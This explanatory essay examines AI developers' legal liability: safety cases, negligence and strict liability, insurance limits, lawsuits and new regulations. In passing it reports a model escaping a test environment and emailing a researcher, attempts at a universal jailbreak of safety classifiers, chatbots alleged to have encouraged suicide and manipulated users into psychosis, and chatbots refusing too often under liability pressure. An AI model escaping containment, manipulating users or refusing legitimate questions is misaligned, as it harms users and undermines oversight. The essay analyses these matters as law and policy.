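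### Can a developer show that a model is safe enough?

Some researchers want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. The argument starts with a claim, such as that releasing Fable 5 won't make serious cyberattacks much more likely. To support that claim, Anthropic has to give evidence that the classifiers block dangerous requests, that attackers can't easily get round them, and that it will catch those who do before they cause much damage.

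Laying out the argument this way lets outsiders challenge individual steps. For instance, the UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak weakens the claim that attackers can't easily get round the classifiers, so the argument has to rely more on catching attackers quickly. Laying out the steps also shows how doubts about each one add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

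Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose hazards they understood, and safety cases are less useful when the risks are numerous or hard to define. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for frontier AI safety cases "nascent", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used them only for particular risks. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a persuasive one could make a company overconfident. Writing one is still worthwhile because it forces the developer to say what it is relying on, but having one is no reason to monitor the model less after release.

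Even a good safety case for release may come too late, because developers usually use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. According to Scorah and Petras, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and emailed a researcher. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve public releases, and that some researchers suspect there is often no proper procedure. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the model may already be in use throughout that time.

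A developer could treat internal use as the first stage of a release, limiting it to a small group of staff, removing unnecessary internet access and agreeing in advance on a rule for when to stop. OpenAI moved in this direction after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also found early signs that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, and began monitoring every internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says that securing its research systems came at great cost and delayed its research, which may explain why it hadn't done so earlier.

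## What does the law require of a developer?

Negligence law is the main law that determines whether an American company may put off an expensive precaution. It requires people to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the main alternative, they must pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were.

### What does an injured person have to prove?

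Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and a woman who follows the advice damages her liver. To win a negligence claim against the developer, she has to show that each of four things is more likely than not.

1. Duty: the developer owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. Causation: that failure led to her injury.
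4. Damage: she suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that courts judge breach by the same standard for everyone in a similar position. A developer can't plead ignorance of a technique that competent developers commonly use, but a court wouldn't expect it to have adopted a research technique that hardly anyone has tried.

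Causation has two parts. The woman must first show that she would have escaped injury if the developer had taken proper care. If it skipped a test that would have missed the fault anyway, skipping the test didn't cause her injury. The link between the developer's carelessness and her injury must also not be too remote or unforeseeable. A developer may argue that a criminal's misuse of its model broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this will often be hard to argue, because frontier developers have publicly warned about such misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and they might do the same for AI companies.

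Blaming the model is a weaker defence. Choi argues that the developer needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and that releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls may itself be careless. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

### When does a precaution cost too much?

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the resulting case in 1947 (United States v. Carroll Towing), compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

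*B < P × L*

When a precaution only reduces a risk, *P* is the chance that it averts the loss. Suppose a two-week delay for testing would cost a developer $6 million and have a 5% chance of averting a $200 million loss. The expected saving is $10 million, so releasing without the delay would be negligent. If the chance were only 2%, the expected saving would be $4 million, and the developer could lawfully release on time. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the two sides' experts would argue about it, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. (Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done.)

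The result can depend on whether *B* includes what the public loses by waiting. Suppose the new model would be worth one cent more than the old one to each of 800 million users over the two weeks. The delay would then cost users $8 million and the developer $6 million, which together exceed the $10 million it is expected to save. The break-even point is half a cent per user.

Benefits to the public probably belong in *B*, since courts consider more than the defendant's own gains and losses. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, weighs a risk against the "utility" of the conduct that creates it. Ramakrishnan points out that judges sometimes refuse to recognise a duty because liability would do too much damage to the community. It would also be odd to count the public's losses from a faulty release and ignore its losses from a delay.

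A developer can easily exaggerate the benefits of a release, and nobody can estimate them precisely. The developer should have to show what users would gain over the model they already have. A court should also consider less burdensome precautions, such as a release to 1% of users, that might avert much of the loss without delaying access for everyone. Even with perfect estimates, the formula lets small conveniences to users cancel out a grave injury to a bystander.

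### Can a developer rely on what its rivals do?

In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither captain heard the storm warnings. The owner argued that tug companies didn't generally supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable in The T.J. Hooper. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, said that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that with some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

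Even if every frontier developer gave outside testers only a week, a court could still find that a week was too short. Industry practice counts as evidence, but more heavily against a developer than for it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat falling below the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while a company that obeys every regulation may still have to pay damages unless the legislature has said otherwise.

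Choi suggests that AI developers might be better suited to the rule for doctors, who are not negligent if they follow an established school of medical practice, even when other doctors strongly disagree. He argues that AI methods are changing too quickly, and vary too much between companies and uses, for courts to settle on one reasonable standard. Expert witnesses would at least have to explain in public what the custom was. But frontier AI's customs would come from a handful of companies racing one another, rather than from a large profession like medicine. If their habits set the legal standard, a developer could excuse a missing precaution as the tug owner did, by pointing out that others in the industry didn't take it either.

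### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Strict liability already covers some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, and so be subject to strict liability, because some risk to computer systems remains whatever safeguards a company uses. Under strict liability, a jury in a case like the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't need to study the latest research to decide what reasonable testing looks like. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data.

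The law professor Gabriel Weil, one of the scholars Ramakrishnan answers, also favours strict liability. He argues that making a company pay for all the harm it causes, rather than only when a court finds it careless, gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand. Choi accepts this reasoning where the developer knows more than anyone else about preventing the harm. But he replies that if nobody knows how to prevent it, strict liability only penalises the developer for releasing the model, though someone who thinks AI isn't ready for the public might want that penalty.

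The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving modified versions. Businesses and individuals who only use a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability on to them. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a few companies' laboratories.

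The bill covers more than sudden disasters, because it adds up deaths over any 12-month period. A chatbot that caused 100 suicides in a year, one at a time, could meet the 100-death threshold. A widely used product would therefore meet it long before an equally dangerous one with few users. After 99 deaths, each family would have to rely on existing law, but one more death would give all 100 families a strict-liability claim. The bill applies only to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, so it would not cover a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

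Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because developers don't collect most of the benefits their models create. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, but earns almost nothing extra from the thousands of people the answers help, it will make the chatbot refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil proposes solving this with a separate government subsidy for useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would collect it and still have the same reason to make the chatbot refuse these questions.

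This objection is strong against strict liability for every harm, but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because an answer about painkillers is unlikely to kill 100 people. Ramakrishnan also objects to narrower rules, arguing that dangerous abilities have no clear boundary. A model that can attack a power grid is plainly dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Finding flaws also helps defenders. The institute's bill partly avoids this problem because liability depends on the harm that occurred, although the model must also have been capable of causing harm on that scale. Strict liability therefore seems a reasonable option for catastrophes, but Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday harms.

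Product liability lies somewhere between the two. It makes companies pay for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that it would therefore miss internal deployment, stolen weights and many open-weight releases. Negligence covers all of these. The gap in product liability matters because internal use can also cause harm, as it did when internal tests led to the Hugging Face break-in.

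### Does the threat of a lawsuit discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan wants courts to make two changes to negligence law. The first would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries. A developer would have to take care not to release a system whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could then sue the developer if it had been careless.

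The second concerns proof. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, Ramakrishnan thinks the jury should be free to infer from this alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow similar inferences when an accident would rarely happen without negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This would make lawsuits less expensive for victims, but give them less reason to look for evidence of how the company made its decisions. He expects them to keep looking, because evidence of outrageous conduct can bring punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish.

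Neither change would solve a problem that Ramakrishnan considers built into tort law, which covers injuries of this kind. Suppose one developer tests its model on users in crisis, finds that 1% of the replies are dangerous and releases it with a partial fix, while another developer never runs the test. If both models contribute to a death, the first developer's own report may be the best evidence against it, and knowing about a serious risk may expose it to punitive damages. The threat of liability therefore favors the developer that didn't test, although society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks.

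A court can reduce the reward for avoiding tests by treating the failure to test as negligent in itself. That works for well-known dangers, such as harm to suicidal users, but a victim can hardly prove that the developer should have run a test nobody else had thought of. Strict liability might help a little more, since a developer that must pay whether or not it was negligent loses less by learning about a fault. It would still have reason to avoid producing evidence that its model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt. That seems right, because an inspector can ask for a missing test while it can still prevent harm.

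### What if the damage is more than the company can pay?

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss is $10 billion, so Hand's formula clearly requires the precaution. Now suppose the developer has $131 billion, the amount that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Anthropic has on hand. If it could pay out no more than that, its expected bill would be only $131 million, far less than the precaution costs. Shareholders would also lose whatever else the company was worth. But even if they stood to lose $1 trillion, their expected loss would be $1 billion, which is still less than the cost of the precaution. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the company still couldn't pay more than it had, whether or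 not it had been careful.

Insurance can help in ordinary cases, since an insurer can charge a careless company more, but Anthropic's own documents suggest that this won't work for a catastrophe. In its October 2026 prospectus, filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is also in the amended version of 10 November. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that Anthropic said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

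Companies list nearly every imaginable danger in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is weak evidence of how likely one is. It is better evidence about the company's insurance, because a company has no obvious reason to understate its coverage. Insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

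Weil's answer is punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example above, suppose the same carelessness was certain to cause a $10 million accident. If a court awarded an extra $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would face the whole expected cost of the catastrophe while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. The award would also be 1,000 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first, which it may not.

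The institute's model bill does not require developers to carry insurance, which is a serious omission in a law about losses of this size. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. A similar fund for AI would compensate more victims, although it couldn't cover a loss beyond the whole industry's means. For losses that large, only rules that apply before release are likely to work.

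### What have the courts decided?

Courts have so far decided very little about whether AI developers were careless.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | A judge let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself | The family sued in August 2025, and its claims were still allegations when Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 |
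| Three suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT led to one suicide and two cases of psychosis | News of the suits came out in October 2026 |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others | Five companies are building systems they can't control | Four advocacy groups sued on 12 November 2026 |

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. She sued the platform's maker and Google for negligence, among other claims. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. The ruling was important because it let claims about a chatbot go forward, but it didn't establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The case has since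 settled, so no jury will decide that question.

In the Raine complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that its chief executive personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has acknowledged the one-week test period, but the family would still have to prove that a longer test would have prevented Adam Raine's death.

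*New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes the three suits reported in October. According to one complaint, 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness before ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If the evidence supports this, it would help answer the objection that he would have been in crisis anyway. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic.

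The November suit is different because the plaintiffs want to prevent harm rather than collect damages. They want the court to freeze the companies' models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems, and relies on incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in and on warnings from the companies' own leaders.

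These groups avoided negligence law, which gives no remedy for a risk that hasn't yet injured anyone. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property because of the practice. Even if every quotation in the complaint is accurate, a judge would have to find that the companies were breaking the law, then decide which models to freeze and for how long. Stopping all new models would also stop the useful ones, and a court in San Francisco is poorly placed to weigh that loss for the whole world.

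### What do the newer rules add?

Legislatures have started to impose duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

| Rule | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Victims get no new right to sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Victims get no new right to sue |
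| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Fines go to the authorities, not to victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | People can claim for harm from defective software without proving negligence | It doesn't cover purely financial loss |
| White House accord | Companies have agreed to internal safety teams and outside auditors | It is voluntary |

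The EU AI Act has the strongest penalties of these laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, which is close to what Ramakrishnan wants for negligence. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a distressed child might recover damages in Europe that American negligence law would not allow. But a company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that even experts can't fully explain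 will probably rely on that defence.

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, but it may gain some legal force through negligence law. If all six companies hire outside auditors, a jury may well ask why another frontier developer didn't.

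### Where does the legal duty fall short?

The law has the most difficulty protecting victims who can't prove what caused their harm. Suppose 100 people in a large group of vulnerable users would have killed themselves in a certain year anyway, and a fault in a chatbot causes another 20 deaths. For each of the 120 families, the chance that the fault caused the death is one in six. Without further evidence, such as a conversation log, every family will lose, because none can prove that the fault was more likely than not the cause. If the chatbot had ten times as many users, the fault would cause 200 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular death would still be one in six. On statistics alone, the families could win only if the fault had more than doubled the risk. A developer that sees these figures knows that it is causing deaths, and it has a moral duty to fix the fault whether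 or not any family could win in court.

Negligence law also leaves out the harm done by too much caution. A patient can sue a developer if careless advice from its chatbot injures her, but she cannot sue it for releasing a better chatbot a year too late to catch a cancer her doctor missed. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore sometimes wait too long to release a system, or make its model refuse questions it should answer. The moral duty of care includes weighing the harm that such delays and refusals cause.

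Anthropic has formally accepted a broader duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This duty is closer to the moral duty than anything in negligence law, and it applies before anyone is injured. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so a bystander endangered by a careless release cannot.
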